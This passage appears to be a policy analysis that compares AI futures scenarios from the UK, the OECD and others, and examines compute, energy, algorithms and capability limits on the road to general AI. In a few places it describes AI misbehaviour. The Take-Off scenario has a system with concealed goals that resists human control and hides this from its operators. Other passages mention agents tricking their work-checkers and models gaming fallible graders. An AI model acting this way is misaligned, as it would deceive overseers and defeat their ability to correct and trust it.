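A high score for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier. A high score for security means AI does what its operators intend and causes less harm in the wrong hands. (Slow Burn scores 2 for distribution in an annex but 3 in the narrative.) The capability score places each story in one of the three trajectories.

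In the scenarios Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. Scarce compute, the limits of present designs and a lack of good data about specialised work cause the slowdown in Slow Burn. In Open Frontier, international conflict cuts the supply of compute. AI writes nearly all code in both scenarios, but skilled people are still better at open-ended work, and the systems retain little of what they learn after release. The scenarios differ in who has the technology. In Slow Burn, businesses allow AI little autonomy, and few people outside junior and routine jobs lose their work. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download come close to the best, so both start-ups and criminals adopt them cheaply.

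The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios assume the same, more capable AI. It matches the average person at most cognitive tasks and completes projects that could take an experienced human a month or longer. It approximates learning on the job by keeping records and being retrained periodically. It also automates much of AI research, but with diminishing returns as compute and good data become scarce. In Augmented Growth, law and custom keep people involved in most work, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, most firms automate many of the jobs that can be done remotely, and only half of the workers replaced find new jobs. This pair is the most useful in the set because it holds the technology constant, which lets a department see how much of the outcome depends on institutions.

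In the Take-Off scenario, automating AI research does not bring diminishing returns. Each generation of systems helps build a better one, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and learn continuously. Training has also given the best system concealed goals, including resisting human control. Its overseers dismiss the warnings because China is close behind and the system hides its behavior well.

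Take-Off is the only scenario with very capable AI, and it also has the worst scores for security and cooperation. A department has no scenario with equally capable but well-governed AI to compare it with, so if a plan fails in Take-Off, nobody can tell whether the AI's ability or its hidden goals are to blame. The office acknowledges a related weakness, which is that its scenarios generally assume better AI is used more widely, although cost, law or culture could keep a very capable system out of most workplaces.

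Even the slow scenarios don't leave AI narrow for good. In its outlook to 2040 for Slow Burn, the office suggests that developers might find new designs and surprise institutions that had stopped paying attention. For Open Frontier, it says that transformative AI may arrive within the decade. The scenarios deal much more with when general AI arrives and who controls it than with whether it arrives.

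### How the stories of 2023 aged

The same annex pairs the new scenarios with their nearest predecessors. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, because the office now considers it unlikely that AI will conclusively disappoint. "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and the office lowered its capability score from 3 to 1 because it now treats the scenario as a slowdown. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy, and the office raised its adoption score from 3 to 5 because job losses on that scale require many firms to adopt AI. "AI on a Knife Edge" absorbed much of "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and became Take-Off, and the office lowered its safety score from 4 to 1. Augmented Growth has no predecessor. The office deliberately left out any largely favourable future in 2023, and added this one to better balance risks and opportunities.

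These score changes understate the shift because the scale also changed. In 2023, the low end of the capability axis was gradual improvement in systems that respond when prompted, under human oversight, and the high end was "initial AGI". In 2026, the low end has AI that automates many digital tasks, and the office notes that even a score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than today's.

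Some of the old scenario plots also dated badly. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", the main surprise of the late 2020s is that open-source developers link several tools into agents that set themselves sub-goals, learn to use other software and carry out long tasks. By June 2026 the office was describing agents that plan and execute longer tasks with minimal help as the existing state of the art, and the leading companies, rather than open-source developers, had built them. The misuse and accidents in the scenario may still come, but its central technical advance had largely happened, several years early.

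Perhaps the most interesting change, which the annex does not mention, is that the office's headline scenarios no longer include a route to mass unemployment without general AI. In the 2023 version of "AI Disrupts the Workforce", fairly narrow systems cause the disruption. Companies are short of text data and data centres, so they tune their models for particular trades and use them in robots and vehicles. In its successor, the disruption comes from general systems that can do most of a remote worker's tasks.

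The drafting schedule made the ageing worse. Officials wrote the first set of scenarios quickly for an international summit in November 2023, and the government published it about a year and a half later. GO-Science had warned that parts might soon become dated. The critical uncertainties behind the scenarios lasted much better than the answers the scenarios gave, and the office kept nearly all of them when it reviewed them after three years. Two developments that it had treated as fairly certain in 2023, more capable frontier models and continued dominance by a few companies, also happened. A department that builds on such work can probably keep the same uncertainties for years, but it will probably need to replace the extremes defined for each one, and any scenario that includes a technical surprise, within two or three years.

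### The OECD's four speeds

Hobbs and colleagues vary one thing, how fast the most capable AI improves up to 2030. Investment, policy and public opinion enter only as causes of faster or slower progress. Each of their four scenarios comes with a historical parallel:

- **Progress Stalls.** Existing methods hit fundamental limits soon after 2025, and the systems of 2030 are those of 2025 in better packaging. Airliners went this way, gaining speed rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then sticking at about 500 knots.
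- **Progress Slows.** The easy gains have gone, as they had in antibiotics after the 1960s. AI handles well-defined jobs that take a person hours or days, and it needs detailed guidance.
- **Progress Continues.** The five years to 2030 bring as much as the five before 2025, in the manner of Moore's law for computer chips. AI performs many month-long professional tasks, provided that they are purely digital.
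- **Progress Accelerates.** Larger training runs, new breakthroughs and AI's own contributions to AI development combine. The parallel is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially after 2000.

The parallels make the shapes easy to remember but are not evidence for them, since one can find a technology to match almost any curve. The scores are more informative, although Hobbs and colleagues stress that they are hypothetical. They use the OECD's nine indicators, on which 5 is human level. The table includes two variants of Progress Continues, "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI".

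| Indicator | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Forgetful AI | Digital-Only AI | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
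| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Nothing in the "Continues" column reaches 5. By this measure, another five years as remarkable as the last five would still leave AI short of human level on every indicator, and general AI by 2030 would require progress to speed up. In the British office's middle trajectory, progress also merely continues, yet AI matches the average human at most cognitive tasks. The office's glossary defines general AI as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks, so by its own definition current trends produce general AI by 2030, although the office doesn't draw that conclusion. In both studies, AI finishes month-long projects, gets round its poor memory with databases and retraining, and needs people to set its direction. The two teams expect much the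 same AI but disagree about where human level lies.

The main scenarios assume that the relative rates of progress across abilities stay roughly as they are, while the variants let them change. In Forgetful AI, self-monitoring, creativity and vision improve on schedule, but larger inputs and regular retraining never produce real learning. In Digital-Only AI, robotics falls further behind. Each variant scores three points lower than Progress Continues, but the points are lost on different abilities. Poor memory also lowers social interaction, which depends on remembering people, and problem solving, which depends on remembering context. Poor physical skill goes with poor vision but does not affect the other abilities. If the scores are about right, failing to solve memory would leave AI further from general than failing to solve robotics, at least under definitions that exclude physical work.

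The lowest scenario is "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variant of Progress Stalls in which training improves coding and mathematics but the improvement doesn't spread to other kinds of problem. The two highest, General AI and Superintelligence, are variants of Progress Accelerates that Hobbs and colleagues label speculative. General AI is the accelerating scenario with the two physical indicators raised to 5, which could happen if developers apply their general training methods more extensively to robots. In this scheme, AI would therefore become general in office work before physical work such as construction. Superintelligence needs advances beyond the accelerating scenario, probably including algorithms that use compute and data much more efficiently.

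### What nine experts told the OECD

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. Eight worked at universities and one at Britain's AI Security Institute. They answered eight questions, including what the best systems would reliably do in 2030, what those systems would still fail at, and when, if ever, AI would exceed people at most relevant abilities with little or no human input.

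The experts expected AI performance in 2030 to be in line with Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought superintelligence was plausible by then, some could imagine progress halting, and some doubted that AI would reach human ability even within decades. Others expected slow progress up to 2030 but human-level systems in later decades. The state of AI in 2030 alone cannot distinguish this path from a lasting failure to reach human level.

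They agreed more about which abilities would improve first. They expected quick gains in mathematics, programming and other areas with well-defined problems and good data, and in agents that work on a computer. They expected slower gains in robotics, creativity, long-range planning and open-ended social tasks, where errors accumulate and much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. They disagreed about whether today's methods could ever produce a working understanding of cause and effect, or original insight. They also noted, as most scenario writers do not, that how much human involvement AI needs in 2030 is partly a design choice, so two societies with the same technology could look quite different.

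Nine interviewees are too few to show what the field believes, and none worked at a company building the leading models. Hobbs and colleagues also don't say how many held each view. They decline to give a central estimate, but the interviews amount to a rough one, somewhere between progress slowing and progress continuing. Their lists of arguments for and against each scenario lean the same way. Against a stall, for instance, they argue that some useful new algorithms will likely appear by 2030 and that further scaling will likely bring at least small improvements.

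### Governance as the variable, and a wall of data

The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) treats the governance of general AI, rather than the speed of AI, as the main unknown. It brings together the three phases of the project's study: interviews with leading figures, a wider survey covering about 40 possible rules and five models of global governance, and five scenarios to 2035. The 55 leaders in the first phase came from the United States, China, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Russia, a wider political spread than in most AI studies. Five people wrote the scenarios, including Ben Goertzel, whose book helped to popularise the term AGI. The scenarios range from failure to success in governing general AI but give little indication of whether it will exist by 2035.

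The Millennium Project's assumptions about the route are clearest in its submission to the United Nations. It assumes that narrow AI leads to general AI and general AI to superintelligence, and *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* says the initial conditions of general AI determine whether superintelligence benefits humanity. If that is right, governments have to agree on rules before general AI arrives, and a good treaty ten years later could be worthless. But this assumes that general AI has a recognisable beginning, when someone could set those conditions. If systems become general one ability at a time, as they do in the British and OECD scenarios, there may be many beginnings, each with a chance to correct mistakes made at the last. The Government Office for Science takes roughly this view when it advises policymakers not to fixate on the threshold of AGI, because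 AI could transform society well before reaching it.

A survey question in The Millennium Project's *Phase 2 AGI Governance Research* (2024) concerned a route that the British and OECD headline scenarios leave out, in which general AI arises from the interactions of many organisations and developers and, like the internet, has no owner. Such a system would resemble the collection of services that Drexler described, but with no company in charge of it. A licensing regime aimed at a handful of large developers would not cover it.

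*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios with two endings each. The most relevant here is "Plateau", in which AI meets technical limits and settles into useful, narrow applications. By 2026, models still fumble basic reasoning, a shortage of data limits progress, and agents learn to trick the programs that check their work instead of mastering the tasks. American investment stalls, Europe builds on open-source models, and by 2027 attention has shifted to small, cheap models that run locally. The scenario is unusually specific, so it can be checked against events. American investment did not stall on the scenario's schedule. The British office reports that outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025. A plateau could still come later, from a higher level and for other reasons.

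### The lowest and highest cases

CFG and the OECD each include a scenario in which AI progress more or less stops, but the British office does not. It lists continued growth in capability among its key findings, and even in its Slow Burn scenario, the AI of 2030 is well ahead of the AI of 2026. The choice of evidence explains part of the difference. For the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their Progress Stalls scenario, AI in 2030 can do software tasks of about four hours with a 50% chance of success. The British office puts the figure at 12 hours for February 2026, so the OECD's lowest scenario was already too low for software when it was published that month. The comparison covers only software, though, and robotics or social skill might still stay at the 2025 level. A ministry that wants to test a plan against a plateau should set the plateau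 at today's level.

The OECD's most advanced scenario goes further than the British one. In the British scenario, Take-Off, AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and robots cope with complex work in many industries. In the OECD's superintelligence variant, AI exceeds the most capable humans at most or all tasks by 2030. The mechanism is much the same in both: AI speeds up AI research while training runs grow and algorithms improve. Hobbs and colleagues describe only abilities in the OECD variant, while Take-Off also includes an arms race, mass unemployment and a system that deceives its operators. Comparing the two as worst cases therefore means comparing a level of ability with a political disaster. The Millennium Project's extremes are outcomes that equally capable machines could bring about. In announcing its book, The Millennium Project (2026) suggested that AI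 could manage much of civilisation's infrastructure and free humanity for other things, or leave people behind as the Neanderthals were left behind.

The British and OECD studies agree closely on the middle of the range, but they are not independent, so their agreement should count for little more than one study would. The British office thanks Hamish Hobbs, first author of the OECD paper, among the outside experts who reviewed its work or gave advice. It also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and to which Hobbs and colleagues contributed. Bengio was also one of the OECD's nine interviewees, and both teams rely on METR's measurements of task length.

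### Plausible and probable

A sceptical official could reasonably complain that the OECD's four scenarios are no use as advice. They range from a plateau to superintelligence within five years, and the OECD neither rules any out nor says how likely each is. Most officials could have worked out for themselves that many outcomes are possible. Calling a scenario "plausible" doesn't help much. In the first British set of scenarios, the word meant that the experts consulted generally felt a scenario could happen, a test that an event with a 2% chance could pass as easily as one with a 60% chance.

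Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing but never more probable. Each British scenario fixes an outcome on six uncertainties. If each outcome had a 60% chance and they were independent, the combination would have a chance of $0.6^6 \approx 0.05$, or about 5%. The real outcomes are linked, so the true figure could be higher. Readers who weight scenarios equally get results that depend on how each study divides the possibilities. Equal weights on the five British scenarios put 20% on the fastest trajectory, while equal weights on the three trajectories put 33% on it. Equal weights on the OECD's four scenarios put 25% on a stall, which the British office leaves out.

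Scenarios are usually defended as a way to test plans rather than to predict which future will occur. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises departments to look for actions that help in several scenarios. If an action helps in all of them, departments don't need to know which one will occur. Examples from its first set of scenarios include tackling bias in AI, teaching people to use AI safely, and strengthening international collaboration. This defence is fair but limited, because few governments needed scenarios to approve of training and cooperation. GO-Science also listed harder choices, such as how open powerful models should be and whether to slow development, where the same action helps in some scenarios and hurts in others. It left those trade-offs to policymakers.

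Some of those choices need less than a full forecast. Suppose a ministry can spend $C$ now on a precaution that would save $B$ in a fast take-off and nothing otherwise. The precaution is worth buying if the probability $p$ of a take-off satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{B}.$$

Scenarios without probabilities can justify cheap insurance against large losses, but they aren't enough for making an expensive choice between futures. A reserve system for paying benefits that would save £1 billion in a take-off is worth £20 million if a take-off is more than 2% likely. An official who finds the Take-Off scenario credible may be comfortable assuming that. If the system costs £400 million, the threshold is 40%, and the official needs a probability estimate, which the British scenarios don't include.

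The 2026 scenarios come without probabilities, so users decide for themselves how much weight to give each one. When Britain's health department adapted them, it took highly capable AI as a baseline assumption and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the strategic question for health and care is how Britain deploys advanced AI, whenever it arrives. That makes sense for studying pressure on the system, but a hospital plan that relies on very capable AI is most likely to fail if the AI turns out to be mediocre, and the department had excluded both scenarios in which that happens. It would have had to justify excluding them if the scenarios had included even a rough probability of slow progress.

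The British office could publish probabilities for its three capability trajectories without changing its stress tests. The trajectories are close to mutually exclusive, and the LEAP panel has already assigned probabilities to three very similar descriptions. The office does have good reason not to assign probabilities to its individual scenarios, since they overlap and the real future will mix them.

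Another remedy is to review scenarios continuously. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a German outlook for the next 36 months, compares three projections of AI progress with current signals. AI tools gather the news, and the institute's experts check the assessments, most recently in August 2026. Like the British office, the institute describes its work as preparation rather than prediction. But it does tell readers which way the evidence is moving, and it can correct an outdated scenario without waiting three years for a new edition.

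## What has to hold for AI to become general

To tell which scenario is coming true, one has to know what each depends on. The fast scenarios depend on developers continuing to get more compute, electricity and data and to improve their algorithms. AI also has to gain several abilities it has so far lacked, and investors, governments and the public have to accept the expense and disruption. Recent evidence on the inputs is plentiful, but evidence on the missing abilities is thinner, and much of it dates from 2025.

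### Compute

Hobbs and colleagues attribute most of the progress in generative AI between 2012 and 2023 to larger models, trained with more compute on more data. General AI may also need something else, but forecasts that put it only a few years away usually assume that compute will keep growing.

For the outlook to 2030, they rely on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a training run could by then use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates how large a run each input, such as electricity, would allow. It found that companies were already discussing data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which would support runs of $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ arithmetic operations, or 500 to 15,000 times the roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ used to train GPT-4.

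In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was that of Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. That is 25 times GPT-4, which leaves a further factor of 400. (Developers disclose less than they used to, so a larger run may well exist.) If compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the remaining time in years is

$$\frac{\ln 400}{\ln g}.$$

The answer depends on which growth rate one uses. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which collects the group's findings up to November 2026, reports two slower rates. The largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months.

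| What sets the pace | Growth per year | Years after Grok 4 | 10,000 times GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute since 2020 | 5 times | 3.7 | Early 2029 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3 times | 5.0 | Mid-2030 |
| AI chips sold | 2.5 times | 6.5 | Early 2032 |

Fivefold growth will be hard to keep up. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, according to Epoch AI, and runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027. Without that third, growth would slow from fivefold to roughly threefold ($5^{2/3} \approx 2.9$), unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

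Data centres are also taking longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, which draws about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls that astonishing and says very large sites typically take one to three years. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years. A company planning on that scale must commit money before it knows how good its next model or two will be.

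The middle row of the table seems the best guide, since a developer can grow faster than the chip market for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. The OECD's figure for 2030 is therefore still achievable, but with little margin, and a delay of a year or two would be unsurprising.

Training also competes for chips with the running of existing models. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for running models appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power. Better software and hardware design have helped, and capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Still, a company that can sell all the output of its chips gives up revenue when it uses them to train a new model.

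### Electricity and the chip supply chain

Hobbs and colleagues expected electricity to begin limiting the growth of training runs around 2030. In November 2026, however, the International Energy Agency (IEA) warned that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory chips and advanced chip packaging were already holding back data-centre construction across the industry, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports. The agency expects the shortages to last for years and lowered its projection of data centres' electricity use because of them. It still projects that their use will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

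The world has enough electricity for one enormous training run, but getting that much power to one place is difficult. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) gives the IEA's figure for all existing data centres as 120 gigawatts, with as much again due by the end of the decade. A 5-gigawatt campus would equal about 4% of today's capacity. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more than the local grids can supply at their peak. A wind or solar farm takes one to five years to build, and new transmission lines can take three to five times longer.

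Developers are trying to avoid relying on the grid. Many plan to burn natural gas on site, and some have installed jet engines as generators, though turbine blades are now scarce as well. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports conditional agreements to buy 45 gigawatts from small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024. Most of this supply is still only promised, and satellite images show many of the gas projects at an early stage. AI data centres are also hard to supply because their demand swings quickly.

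Even so, the biggest sites keep growing. The IEA tracks 93 data centres built specially for AI, and their capacity rose about tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. It should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete. The evidence so far suggests that the industry would have grown even faster with better grids.

### Data and algorithms

The supply of human-written text is finite, and the largest models have already used much of what is on the internet. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* says that finding enough data for the biggest training runs may be hard, but that developers can overcome the problem by adding images, video and model-generated data. Generated data works best where its quality can be checked. A program can reject a faulty proof, but there is no comparable test for the quality of a novel or a diagnosis, so the shortage of data limits progress much less in some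 fields than in others.

Better algorithms reduce the need for other inputs. From 2012 to 2023, the compute required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in compute, this gives a 14-fold yearly increase in what the compute can achieve. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the increase is sevenfold.

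It could fall further. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers may need growing compute to find better algorithms, because they have to test ideas in large experiments. If so, a shortage of chips would slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress. How far AI can take over this research matters more for the later stages of the path than for the inputs available today.

### Why mathematics and code improve first

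Since 2024, much of the progress has come from a second stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. It then attempts problems step by step and receives a reward when it succeeds.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a well-known example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, explains that its training compared groups of answers against fixed rules. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training then calculates

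$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. It makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely in future and the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight are correct, each correct one scores about $+1.7$ and each wrong one about $-0.6$. If all eight are wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

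This procedure needs an enormous number of attempts and a quick, reliable way to mark them. Developers can check mathematics against known answers and run code against tests. But it may take years to find out whether a business strategy works, and experienced teachers disagree about what makes a good lesson. Developers can use people or other models as markers, but people are slow, and a model trained against a fallible marker may learn to get high marks instead of doing the job well.

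A lot therefore depends on whether skill gained on checkable problems carries over to problems whose answers are hard to check. If practice at proofs also makes a model better at diagnosing patients, developers could reach general AI by continuing to train on mathematics and code. Otherwise they need separate data and graders for each field, and AI becomes general one field at a time, with the work that is hardest to grade coming last or never.

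Hobbs and colleagues concluded in late 2025 that gains from this kind of training seemed to generalise less well than gains from the first stage. Stanford HAI contrasts the 2025 Olympiad gold medal with a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%.

On the other side, models scored between 60% and 90% on tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. But those tests have answer keys too, so developers can train for them directly. In a more informative study, experts compared the work of AI and of people on tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing and industrial engineering. They judged the best model's work as good as or better than the human work 47.6% of the time. The tasks were digital and precisely specified, though, and working out what needs doing is often the harder part of a job. AI's abilities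 are clearly spreading to some extent, but nobody has shown that they extend to open-ended work.

### Learning, self-checking and unfamiliar problems

Models retain little after release because changing their parameters to fit new material tends to damage what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Without a remedy, AI can't become general under any definition that requires lasting learning, and it will perform poorly in any job where a newcomer needs months to become useful.

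The usual workaround, giving the model notes and other records with each request, can take a lot of computation. In the standard design, the model compares every piece of the input with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the work. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how long several models took to begin answering. The wait grew quadratically with input length for two versions of GPT-5.6, but nearly in proportion to length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

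That makes the workaround much cheaper. It can apparently also work very well over short periods. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but only when software preserved its reasoning. It is much less certain that notes can replace months of practice, because much of what experienced workers know is never written down.

In late 2025 AI systems were also still substantially worse than people at monitoring and correcting their own reasoning, which limited how long they could work alone. This is partly because the same model that makes a mistake also judges whether its work is correct. Developers train models to state how sure they are and have several agents check one another. For the agent in the earlier example, which gets 5% of its steps wrong, a checker that caught four-fifths of the errors in time to fix them would raise the chance of completing 20 steps from 36% to 82%.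 However, copies of one model probably miss many of the same errors, so a real checker may catch fewer than its test score suggests.

Even so, agents have become more reliable. Their accuracy on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% over the period Stanford HAI covers, to within six percentage points of human performance. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, twice as long as the best model could manage in April. These results measure task completion, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from better self-monitoring and how much from making fewer mistakes in the first place.

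Problems unlike anything in the training data are a harder test. Some researchers argue that models mostly memorise and fill in gaps between examples, and that their huge store of knowledge makes weak reasoning hard to see. If so, scaling would eventually stop helping, since no training set covers every situation. But Hobbs and colleagues also cite studies of models' internal workings which found that models form abstract concepts and use them to make predictions. In other experiments, models reasoned inconsistently on problems beyond their training data. Models also did much worse on reasoning tasks in languages with little written material, which is hard to explain if they had learned to reason independently of their training text.

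Reinforcement learning can take AI beyond imitation because it rewards success rather than resemblance to human work. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, found moves that commentators described as unlike those of human players. Some newer systems generate many candidate solutions, keep the best and vary them again. Both methods need a clear score, so they produce novel solutions most easily in fields where answers are easiest to check. Astra's near-perfect result in unfamiliar environments is the best recent sign that this ability extends somewhat further, though those environments also had definite goals to discover.

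### People and physical objects

Managing a team or calming a frightened patient requires a system to follow several people at once, remember its history with each and notice when the mood changes. Training for this is hard because feedback arrives late and people disagree about who handled a conversation well. A company can automate a lot of routine service by giving the model a customer's past messages, but staff still have to handle the delicate cases. Hobbs and colleagues listed dynamic social situations among AI's weak areas in 2025.

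Physical skill has the clearest measurements. Stanford HAI reports that robots completed 89.4% of tasks in a simulated test of handling objects but only 12% of real household tasks. Robots have no internet-sized collection of recorded movements to learn from, and small errors add up over a long sequence of actions. A robot that works well in one kitchen may fail in another. Researchers are using simulation and models that predict how objects will behave, and cheaper components let more laboratories collect data. Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on either, a hint that robots may be able to learn some physics from video.

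Driverless cars have advanced much further. Waymo was providing about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, and its Chinese competitor Apollo Go completed 11 million driverless rides in 2025. But driving is largely a matter of avoiding contact, and a household robot has to touch nearly everything. The companies also operate mostly in places with mild weather, and people can help remotely when a car gets stuck.

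### Money, politics and consent

AI development needs large investments before they earn a return. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts capital spending by the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and forecasts a 75% rise in 2026, to at least $700 billion. Five of these companies now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production. Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. It considers this justifiable if AI can automate a significant share of work, since AI companies' revenue has been tripling each year.

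Revenue depends on whether customers get something for their money, and early studies disagreed on this. In two randomised trials cited by Hobbs and colleagues, coding assistants made software developers 26% and 30% faster. In a third, experienced developers became about 20% slower but believed they had sped up. Those tools are now old, and spending has since grown. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But investors can change their minds quickly. Between the start of 2026 and November, a fund of companies that supply AI infrastructure lost over 43% of its value.

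Capable AI earns revenue only if people adopt it. The Government Office for Science finds barriers to adoption in all of its scenarios, even those where AI is very capable. If a hospital's lawyers or nurses block one system, the hospital won't pay for the next.

Regulation could help or hinder progress towards general AI. Governments decide who gets electricity and water, and Chile temporarily halted one data-centre project over its water use. The office also says American policy has moved away from safety and towards growth. Opposition to data centres often starts with electricity bills. The IEA has found no clear relationship so far between new data centres and higher prices, but households can end up paying when a grid operator upgrades the network for one large customer and spreads the cost. Newer cooling designs need no fresh water supply, so the complaint about water use has a technical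 solution.

International conflict affects who can buy chips. The data centre that Huawei built with its own chips at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This compares two sites, not two countries, but the gap is large. Yet in March 2026 the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 2.7% in a ranking based on users' votes, which is a rough measure because developers can tune their models to win votes. Still, a shortage of the best chips does not seem to stop a determined country from competing.

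### What LEAP asked

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its article on the round reports their dates and probabilities, but the factors are in the fuller results on the panel's website. Under the panel's definition, a system can count as AGI even if robots remain clumsy, but not if it costs more than five times as much to run as human labour.

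Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle for long. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, the cost of a system 45 times as expensive as a person would fall to the limit within a year.

Earlier forecasts from the same panel cover two other conditions, electricity supply and customer adoption. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert expects AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030, about seven times its share at the time, and to assist in 18% of working hours, about four times the share then. These forecasts suggest that the median expert did not expect limits on the grid or reluctant customers to halt AI.

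### Stopping and delaying

If more time and money, spent on methods that people already understand, will eventually end a shortage, that shortage only delays general AI. Shortages of electricity, chips, packaging and memory are all of this kind. In the calculation above, a training run happens about a year and a half later if growth follows chip sales instead of the largest data centres. Local protests usually move or delay a project, and export controls leave a country with fewer or worse chips. Several of these delays could coincide, but none of them sets an upper limit on what AI can do.

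Progress could stop if AI systems cannot retain what they learn, reason about unfamiliar problems, or extend their skills beyond tasks with checkable results. If notes turn out to be a poor substitute for learning, bigger models running in larger data centres will still forget. If nobody can mark open-ended work reliably, training with more compute will still lack a useful reward signal. Researchers might solve either problem next year, but they can't schedule a solution the way engineers schedule the construction of a substation. Weak self-monitoring looks less serious, because agents have become more reliable without a complete solution to it.

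A lack of physical skill could keep AI from meeting the definition of HLMI or the OECD's definition of general AI, but not LEAP's. Social understanding matters even for office work, because much of that work involves dealing with colleagues and clients.

Changes in investment or regulation could delay general AI or stop it. If investors lost confidence and the market crashed, the research and most of the chips would remain, so the effort would probably be set back by years rather than ended. A ban in one country would shift the work elsewhere, but an agreement that the United States and China both enforced could halt it for as long as they kept to it. A delay would most plausibly become a long stop if technical and financial trouble combined. If developers still hadn't produced the missing abilities while their bills kept growing, investors would have good reason to leave, and developers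 would then lose the compute they needed to look for a solution.

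## Whether machines can surpass humans in every domain

Missing abilities and a shortage of money can delay general AI by years or decades, but some philosophers and cognitive scientists claim that machines will never match human thinking, however long engineers work on it. Others doubt that "better than humans at everything" means anything. If either group is right, forecasters are predicting a date for an event that can't happen, and ministries should not prepare for the fastest scenarios.

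### The case for possibility

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the affirmative case premise by premise, so that opponents could see what they would have to deny. The full argument goes on to an explosion of intelligence, but the part about surpassing humans needs only three premises:

1. Human thinking is a physical process that people could in principle reproduce in an artificial system.
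2. Nothing fixes the upper limit for such systems at human level.
3. Research will eventually get there, by present methods or new ones, unless something stops it.

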